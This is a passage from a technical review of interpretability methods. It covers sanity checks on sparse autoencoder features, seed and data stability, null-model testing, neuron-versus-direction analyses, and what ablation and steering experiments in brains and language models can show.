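If the reply is right, a label such as "the word bridge" may be accurate even when it scores well on a feature from a random network. But a good score alone does not show that a model has learned the concept of a bridge. To show that, a researcher would need evidence that the model's feature does something the random network's features do not, such as firing on a description of the bridge that never uses the word.

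### Random dictionaries for a trained model

A researcher can also leave the model alone and randomise the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three restricted kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B:

- **Frozen decoder.** The features' directions stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only when the features fire.
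- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine when a feature fires stay random. Training adjusts the firing thresholds and the directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random start must stay at 0.8 or above.

The restricted SAEs scored close to ordinary ones, with 0.87 versus 0.90 for automatic labels, 0.69 versus 0.72 for identifying concepts from a few features, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for changing one fact without changing others. The gap was somewhat larger for explained variance, at 0.79 versus 0.85.

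The restricted SAEs were still partly trained, however. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn to fire a feature on a particular concept. A soft-frozen direction can also change substantially, since a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction allows a learned component 0.6 times the length of the vector. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The experiment shows that these scores can't establish that an SAE has found the right directions, but trained features may still be better than random ones.

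Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs more directly, on simulated activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE, which fixes the number of active features per token, recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the number per batch, recovered only 3 directions, though it explained about 67% of the variance. With more realistic frequencies, the TopK SAE recovered 43% and the other designs 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common directions. The 65% of variance that Templeton and colleagues reported is therefore weak evidence that their SAEs recovered the model's own directions.

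### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability researchers need more than corrections for multiple tests. It proposes to treat every explanation as an estimate. Researchers should state which questions an explanation is supposed to answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. The quality of an explanation $e$ is then its average error over the questions $q$:

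$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[D(\text{the model's answer to } q,\ \text{the answer } e \text{ predicts})\right]$$

For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, each question could be whether the feature fires on a particular passage, each explanation could be a possible label, and the error could be the share of passages for which a label's prediction is wrong. If "Golden Gate Bridge" and "San Francisco landmarks" predict equally well, the researcher should report both labels. Passages about Alcatraz would help decide between them. Adding questions can reduce the number of labels that predict every answer correctly, but never increase it.

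The researcher also applies the whole method to $B$ null models, such as copies with random weights, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null models that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

This test is the one from the Jennifer Aniston study, with random networks instead of random groups. With 20 null models, the smallest possible P value is 0.048.

The paper tried this on linear probes with 100 null models. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but not significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. The test used 1,000 sentences, and a larger one might detect an advantage over the random versions, since the gap grew in the later layers. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places with an $R^2$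 of about 0.45 from the embeddings alone. Passing these embeddings through random layers lowered this to 0.38, and probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than probes on the random ones. But the embeddings came from the trained model, so comparing against this null model measures only what the layers after the embeddings add.

The proposal is sound for probes but harder to apply to SAE features. Feature 12,345 in one SAE has no counterpart in an SAE trained on a random network. A researcher would need to search each dictionary for the feature that best detects the concept, then compare their scores. That would also account for multiple testing, because every search would cover the same number of features. But 20 null models would require training 20 more SAEs. The paper suggests simpler null models, such as rotating the activations, but this is a weak test for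 SAEs. The old features would no longer fit the rotated activations, while a retrained SAE could learn rotated versions of the same features and score as well as before.

Outscoring the null models also shows only that training made a difference. A feature labelled "San Francisco landmarks" might outscore every random network and still have the wrong label. The framework also lets researchers choose questions that favour a preferred label. It only requires them to disclose the choice, which at least allows readers to object.

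### Retraining with another seed

If several dictionaries fit a model equally well, the features a researcher finds may depend on the random values training starts from. Korznikov and colleagues observed that directions in ordinary SAEs stay close to their random starting values while the error falls, which is a reason to expect this dependence.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

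By this rule, 42% of features were shared in an SAE with about 32,000 features on Pythia-160M, and 30% in an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Across nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no match in any of the others. Many unmatched features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 for predicting the feature's activity, but its closest counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10.

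Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other SAEs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the others, about 10% reappeared in at most 5%, and the average feature reappeared in 75%. Features reappeared much more often than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, but Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a smaller dictionary. With longer training, the share of unstable features fell and levelled off at about 8%.

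Unstable features contributed little to the SAE's approximation. They fired less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable features still damaged the approximation far more. The labels of unstable features also mentioned word fragments more often (39% against 11%).

The individual features changed between SAEs, but the space they covered was largely the same. Two SAEs can divide the same low-dimensional region into different features, just as two people can describe every point on a map using different pairs of axes, such as north and east or north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation in which 20 of 100 known directions lay in a single plane. SAEs reliably found the other 80, but features for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The simulation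 shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produces all of them in real models.

Stability, unlike label scores, also distinguished trained from untrained networks. In SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2, a far smaller share of features was stable, but many automatic labels still scored well.

However, stable features aren't necessarily correct. ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable features (0.3%) but explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs of similar sparsity. Features can also match because the SAEs started from the same random numbers. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google had used the same seed for every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection, which probably helped researchers in an earlier study match features between layers.

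### Retraining with more data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used Paulo and Belrose's criteria to compare SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B. "Same partner" leaves out the cosine requirement.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, shared |
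|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

The SAEs trained on 25 to 50 million tokens approximated the model's activations about as well as the reference did, and several other benchmark scores were close. Yet most of their features did not meet the stricter standard. Paired features with low similarity could have quite different labels. In one pair, the small SAE's feature responded to the word "average" near mathematical expressions, while its partner responded to mathematical formatting and code.

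We would also have to compare two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens each to know how much of the gap more data could close. The real gap may also be larger than the table shows, because the SAEs probably started from the same random weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, both features have the same index number in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different.

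A researcher who reports a hit rate for one feature should therefore train several SAEs with different seeds, search each for the best feature by the same rule, and report the range of hit rates. Comparing the texts on which the features fire is also safer than relying on cosine alone. If two directions have a cosine of 0.7, projecting one onto the other keeps only about half of its squared length, so the two features may fire on different passages.

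Features can change when someone retrains only the SAE and leaves the language model unchanged. Neurons in a brain do not raise this problem in the same form, because two researchers who analyse one recording are studying the same cells, whatever random numbers their software uses. Spike sorting comes closest to the problem, because its results depend on the settings. A neuroscientist who records from another patient will find different neurons, but this is like retraining the language model itself, which also produces different artificial neurons.

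### Neurons or directions

A language model's neurons are the same for every researcher, which makes them attractive to measure. But a network can keep two functions separate without giving either one its own neurons. Suppose a model stores grammar $g$ and meaning $m$ in two neurons with the values $(g+m)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(g-m)/\sqrt{2}$. Each neuron responds to both, so neither looks selective. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one direction that carries only $g$ and another that carries only $m$.

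Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such hidden separation. They divided each network's activations into parts in three ways: by grouping the neurons, by rotating the axes before dividing them, and by using a more general linear transformation that does not keep the axes at right angles. In small networks trained on cognitive tasks, they tested for a double dissociation, in which removing one part harms only one task and removing the other harms only the other task.

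In one type of network, groups of neurons had a dissociation score of 0, so a study of neurons alone would have found no separation. Rotation raised the score to 0.37, and the general transformation raised it to 0.47. In another type, the neurons were specialised and scored 0.59 before any transformation.

Saha and colleagues tested whether one part of language models' activations was better for finding sentences with the same grammar and another for finding sentences with the same meaning. A score of 0 means that both parts work equally well, and 1 means that searching with the wrong part, such as the grammar part when looking for the same meaning, finds no matches.

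| Division of the activations | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| After rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| After a general linear transformation | 0.94 | 0.66 |

These are scores for the single closest sentence. They are good evidence that the two kinds of information are more separate than they appear in individual neurons, but they don't show that the model uses the two separately, because this experiment didn't remove anything from the model. More flexible transformations also have more ways to succeed. Saha and colleagues tested on new sentences and report controls suggesting that the transformations reveal structure already in the network. They also note that paraphrases often share words, which could make meaning easier to separate. An untrained network would preserve those shared words, so it would be a useful null model here too.

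Measuring individual neurons limits the search to a fixed, finite set, but can miss a concept that lies along another direction. Searching over directions can capture that concept, but there are infinitely many of them, so the search has more chances to find a false match, and a retrained SAE may learn different ones. If the features for a concept change with the seed but span the same small subspace each time, a researcher could measure the subspace instead. The hit rate and false-alarm rate of a probe restricted to that subspace could depend much less on how one dictionary divides it.

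## What happens when selective units are removed or amplified

Hit rates, tuning curves and comparisons between languages show what makes a unit respond, but not whether the rest of the network uses the response. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, warn that some neurons may only reflect information that later stages of the brain don't use. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex respond consistently to the offset between the two eyes' images even when light and dark are reversed in one image, but people see no coherent depth in such pictures. To find out whether a response matters, a researcher has to change it and observe what happens.

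### Lesions, silencing and stimulation

Neuroscientists can destroy tissue (a lesion), silence it for a few hours with a drug such as muscimol, or make neurons fire by passing current through an electrode.

Stimulation sometimes confirms what a recording suggests. One patient saw a blue-purple colour when researchers stimulated a site that responded most strongly to blue-purple. Results for face-selective sites have been less consistent. In one study that Cicmil and Krug describe, stimulating two-thirds of these sites caused face-related hallucinations or stopped patients from naming familiar faces. In another, stimulating a well-known face area produced either nothing or a simple spot of light. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* tested 24 face-selective sites and found that a current distorted the patient's view of a face at only some of them.

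When silencing or damaging an area harms one ability, the area may be specialised for that ability, or the task may be harder than the others. Neuroscientists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one area harms the first ability but spares the second, and damage to another area does the reverse. In the classic case, some patients could understand language but no longer speak it, while others spoke fluently but made little sense and could not understand. Task difficulty alone cannot explain both results, because the harder task should be the more impaired one in both groups. Saha and colleagues tested for this pattern in small networks.

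Brannon and Platt, who had helped describe the parietal neurons with monotonic tuning for number, later tested whether that part of the brain has a special role in judging number. In DeWind, Peng and colleagues (2017), *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus*, two monkeys chose either the group with more red dots or the group with the redder dots, depending on the task. The two tasks were about equally difficult and required the same eye movements. Silencing either of two areas known to contain number neurons impaired both judgements to a similar degree.

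Without the colour task, the result would have seemed to prove that these areas handle number. The drug also silenced all the other neurons there, so the experiment can't show what the number neurons do by themselves.

### When sudden silencing misleads

Silencing an area can also disrupt other areas that depend on its input. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. When they silenced part of the motor cortex with muscimol, the rats performed much worse. Yet rats with permanent damage to a larger part of the motor cortex performed normally when tested 5 to 10 days later, without any practice in between. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the team noticed the discrepancy after accidentally damaging one rat's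 motor cortex during an injection.

In zebra finches, silencing a region called Nif severely degraded the birds' songs within about 20 minutes, but birds with a permanent Nif lesion sang almost normally when they resumed two days later. Nif sends input to HVC, a region that controls the timing of song. Recordings from four birds showed that HVC's activity fell sharply just after a one-sided Nif lesion, then recovered over hours and days, along with the song. The song had degraded because HVC lost input it needed at the time to stay active, not because Nif supplies the song.

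Otchy and colleagues call a brain area permissive if a behaviour needs its activity but gets no essential information from it, and instructive if it supplies such information. Sudden silencing alone can't distinguish the two.

Switching off a unit in a language model is more like the muscimol injection than the lesion, because the model's weights don't adjust to the loss. The closest equivalent to the recovered birds would be a model trained further with the unit missing. But some compensation can happen at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that when researchers remove an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), later components partly make up for it, by an amount that varies with the input.

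### Removing class-selective units from image networks

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether the most selective units in an image network are also the most important. They used three networks, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet). They measured each unit's selectivity with CCMAS, the index that compares its mean response to its preferred class with its mean response to all other classes. They then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images increased.

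| Network | Rank correlation between selectivity and damage |
|---|---|
| Digits | 0.095 |
| Ten classes | −0.428 |
| 1,000 classes | No clear relationship |

Selectivity was therefore a poor predictor of a unit's importance. The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers of that network showed no relationship. Pooling the layers may also have contributed to the correlation, because units in deeper layers were more selective but removing them did less damage.

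The selectivity index may be part of the explanation. As the example of the quiet unit showed, CCMAS can be high for a unit that responds to very few examples of its class, and removing such a unit should do little harm. But Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which is also high for units that carry information about several classes.

Averaging the damage over all classes can also hide a unit's importance to one class. Suppose removing one unit makes a network misclassify every lamp. With 1,000 equally common classes, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. Removing another unit that helps slightly with every class might lower accuracy by 1 point in each class, and so by 1 point overall. The second unit looks at least ten times as important, although the network can't recognise lamps without the first.

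Later work supports this concern. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that when Zhou and colleagues removed class-selective units, accuracy fell for particular classes but often rose for others, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. The classes that lost accuracy were not always the ones the units responded to most. Another group found that removing selective units one at a time had little effect, but the results of removing many together suggested that the units were useful.

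### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos avoided ablation by changing how selective a network became during training. They added the average selectivity of its units, $\mu_{SI}$, to the training objective:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Training reduces the loss, so a negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ encourages it. The table shows results for the network ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, with 20 training runs per setting.

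| $\alpha$ | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | About the same as at 0 |
| 5 | Above 0.35 | About 25% |

Reducing selectivity by more than a third improved accuracy by 2 points. In a second network, trained on CIFAR-10, reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network, even at the weakest setting. Most units remained active on at least 80% of images after accuracy had clearly fallen, so units that stopped responding don't fully explain the drop.

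Penalizing selectivity in single units could move it to directions that combine several units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective combinations. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed. The networks may thus have kept class-selective directions near the output. This matters for SAEs because their features are also directions.

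The experiment is good evidence that image networks can classify well with units that are much less selective. It does not show that an ordinary network doesn't use its selective units, because a network trained under the penalty could learn another solution, just as the finches could sing after losing Nif. Ablation is still the more direct test of what a given network uses.

Both studies also measure selectivity for classes, such as "lamp". Morcos and colleagues state that they did not test selectivity for other features, so we can't infer from either result how important a curve detector or an SAE feature is.

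### Removing language neurons

Wu and colleagues ran a more specific ablation in their 17 language models. They compared the damage to Chinese with the damage to English, rather than measuring average damage, using 44 matched sentences in each language. They used 32 of these to choose neurons and measured the effect on the 12 held out.

They ranked neurons by the average size of $a \cdot \partial L/\partial a$, where $a$ is the neuron's activation and $L$ is the model's loss in predicting the next token. This product estimates how much the loss would change if the activation were zero, since for a small activation

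$$L(0) \approx L(a) - a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

They set the top-ranked neurons for one language to zero and calculated how much more the loss rose in that language than in the other. Here are the results for four models:

| Model | Removing Chinese neurons: extra damage to Chinese | Removing English neurons: extra damage to English | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8 | −0.7 | 9.1 |
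| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.8 | −4.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.7 | 6.5 |

Removing Chinese-selective neurons hurt performance in Chinese significantly more than in English in all 17 models. Removing English-selective neurons hurt performance in English significantly more than in Chinese in only five of them, so only those five showed a full double dissociation.

The sum of the Chinese and English scores was significantly positive in all 17, which is better evidence than the Chinese result alone. If Chinese is more fragile, so that removing any important neurons does an extra amount of damage $F$ to it, this adds $F$ to the Chinese score and subtracts $F$ from the English score, so it cancels in the sum. A positive sum therefore suggests that the two groups of neurons differ in which language they support, provided the extra damage is about the same in both ablations.

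The size of an effect can also be hard to interpret. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, removing neurons selective for Chinese raised the surprisal of the tokens in a Chinese sentence by an average of 10.7 nats, compared with 0.5 for an English sentence. An increase of 10.7 nats divides the probability of the correct token by about 44,000. Guessing uniformly among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a surprisal of only 11.8 nats, so the damaged model probably did worse than guessing. It may have predicted English words instead, or the ablation may have disrupted later layers, as silencing Nif disrupted HVC. Reading text generated by the damaged model would help to distinguish these explanations.

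The results also depended on how Wu and colleagues chose the neurons. When they re-ranked neurons in nine models by how much more active each was in one language than in the other, the Chinese and English effects were each significant in seven models. Because these counts are equal, it is safer to conclude that the advantage for Chinese disappeared, although the paper describes a reversal. The neurons most active in English text are not necessarily those with the largest effect on the loss, so a study that used only one ranking could have reached a confident but misleading conclusion about which language has its own neurons.

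### Amplifying a neuron or a direction

Wu and colleagues also tried to make models write about a concept by amplifying activity. When they fixed the single neuron most selective for the concept at a high value, the model's output got worse without turning to the concept. Steering along a direction spread over many neurons did work. They calculated the direction by averaging the model's activations on sentences about the concept, such as Paris, and subtracting the average for neutral sentences. They then added it to the activations $h$:

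$$h' = h + c\,\|h\|\,\hat d$$

Here $\hat d$ is the direction scaled to length 1, and $c$ sets the size of the change relative to the activations. With $c$ = 0.2, the setting of a short story by Llama-3.1-8B changed to a Parisian street with a view of the Eiffel Tower. With $c$ = 0.35, the model only repeated "Parisian" and "Paris France".

Setting the size of the added direction relative to $\|h\|$ makes models easier to compare. Without this adjustment, its length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activations' length across models, so the same nominal strength could produce a relative change more than twice as large in one model as in another.

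The researchers also required that the Paris direction favour words about Paris over words about Tokyo, that the Tokyo direction do the opposite, and that random directions do neither. These controls rule out the possibility that any large disturbance would have had the same effect. They don't show that the Paris direction represents the whole concept of Paris, because the test counted words such as "Paris" and "French", and some of the sentences used to find the direction contained the same words.

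A neuron may help represent a concept even if amplifying it alone doesn't produce the expected effect. Many neurons may represent the concept together, and a high value in only one of them may be a pattern that never occurs in normal use.

### Interpretability and usefulness for steering

If a feature's label accurately describes what activates it, one might expect that amplifying the feature would make the model write about the labelled concept. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested this with 90 SAEs of five designs, trained on three models. They gave each SAE two scores:

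- **Interpretability.** The score is how often a language model correctly predicts from a feature's label whether a new passage activates it.
- **Steering.** The researchers amplify a feature while the model answers an instruction. A judge rates from 0 to 2 how well the answer includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that only repeats the concept word can't score well.

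Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, meaning that the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs. Ignoring ties, the correlation is the share of pairs in which the same SAE is better on both scores, minus the share in which each SAE is better on one.

Many features hardly affect the output, so Wang and colleagues then selected features that, when amplified, strongly changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. This roughly doubled the average steering score in all three models. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, it rose from 0.13 to 0.33, which is still low on a scale that ends at 2. The correlation between steering score and interpretability fell to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero and means that the two measures ordered about 54% of pairs the same way.

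One reason the two scores could differ is that an SAE's encoder weights $w_i$ determine when a feature fires, while steering adds the decoder direction $d_i$. An accurate description of the texts that activate a feature therefore describes $w_i$, but the effect of adding $d_i$ also depends on how later layers process it.

A modest relationship may remain, because the 95% confidence interval for the second correlation runs from −0.06 to 0.22 and overlaps with the interval for the first (0.16 to 0.42). Wang and colleagues also tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which could add noise to the scores. Most importantly, they compared whole SAEs, so features with accurate labels may still steer better than features with poor ones within the same SAE.

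### What an ablation can show

If removing a unit has no effect, the network may not use it, or other units may do the same job. *Methods matter*, a review of methods for interfering with the brain, reports that permanently removing either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus causes only temporary problems with eye movements, but removing both causes lasting ones. The same can happen with features in a language model. Suppose a later unit fires when its total input exceeds 1, and four features each contribute 1 on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. If any one feature is removed, the total is 3 and the unit still fires, but removing three stops it from firing. A researcher who ablated one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that the model used none of the four.

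Part of the effect of removing a unit may come from the value that replaces its activation. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 5 and 7. Setting it to zero removes both the variation, which carries information, and a constant of about 6 that later layers adapted to during training. Replacing it with its average removes only the variation. But if a neuron is at zero on 95% of inputs and at 10 on the rest, its average is 0.5, a value it never normally takes. This may be why Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average did more damage than fixing them at zero.

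Most SAE features are usually zero, so zero is a reasonable replacement value. Setting a feature to zero can still create an unusual combination of activations if related features stay active. Amplification goes wrong more easily, as with the repeated "Parisian", so researchers should at least test values that the feature reaches in ordinary text.

Even a clean effect shows only that the unit matters, which Hu and colleagues call causal relevance. They distinguish this from the unit's causal role, which is what it contributes. They recommend stating the proposed role in advance and using it to predict what should change and what should stay the same. If the bridge feature supplies the identity of the bridge, removing it should make "San Francisco" less likely after "The Golden Gate Bridge is in", but have little effect on the sentence's grammar or on a question about the Eiffel Tower. Removing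 a feature for the Eiffel Tower should affect the Eiffel Tower question but have little effect on the Golden Gate Bridge sentence.

### Describing responses separately from effects

Selectivity measures are still useful for detection. Someone monitoring a model for deceptive text needs a feature with a known hit rate and false-alarm rate, and the feature can work as a detector even if later layers don't use it. But preventing the deception by removing a feature requires knowing the feature's effect, which even a perfect hit rate doesn't establish.

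Causal tests also depend on a good description of what a unit responds to. Without one, a researcher wouldn't know which passages to check for damage and which to use as a comparison. If the model relies on a feature only for one rare concept, the average damage over all text could be tiny.

A report on the bridge feature could therefore give its hit rate, false-alarm rate and cutoff. It could separately give the change in the model's predictions when the feature is set to zero, on passages about the bridge and on passages about other landmarks. If the feature detects the bridge well but setting it to zero has no measurable effect, it can still serve as a monitor. But someone should repeat the check whenever the model is trained further, because training could change how the model handles the concept without changing the feature, or change the feature without hurting the model's performance.
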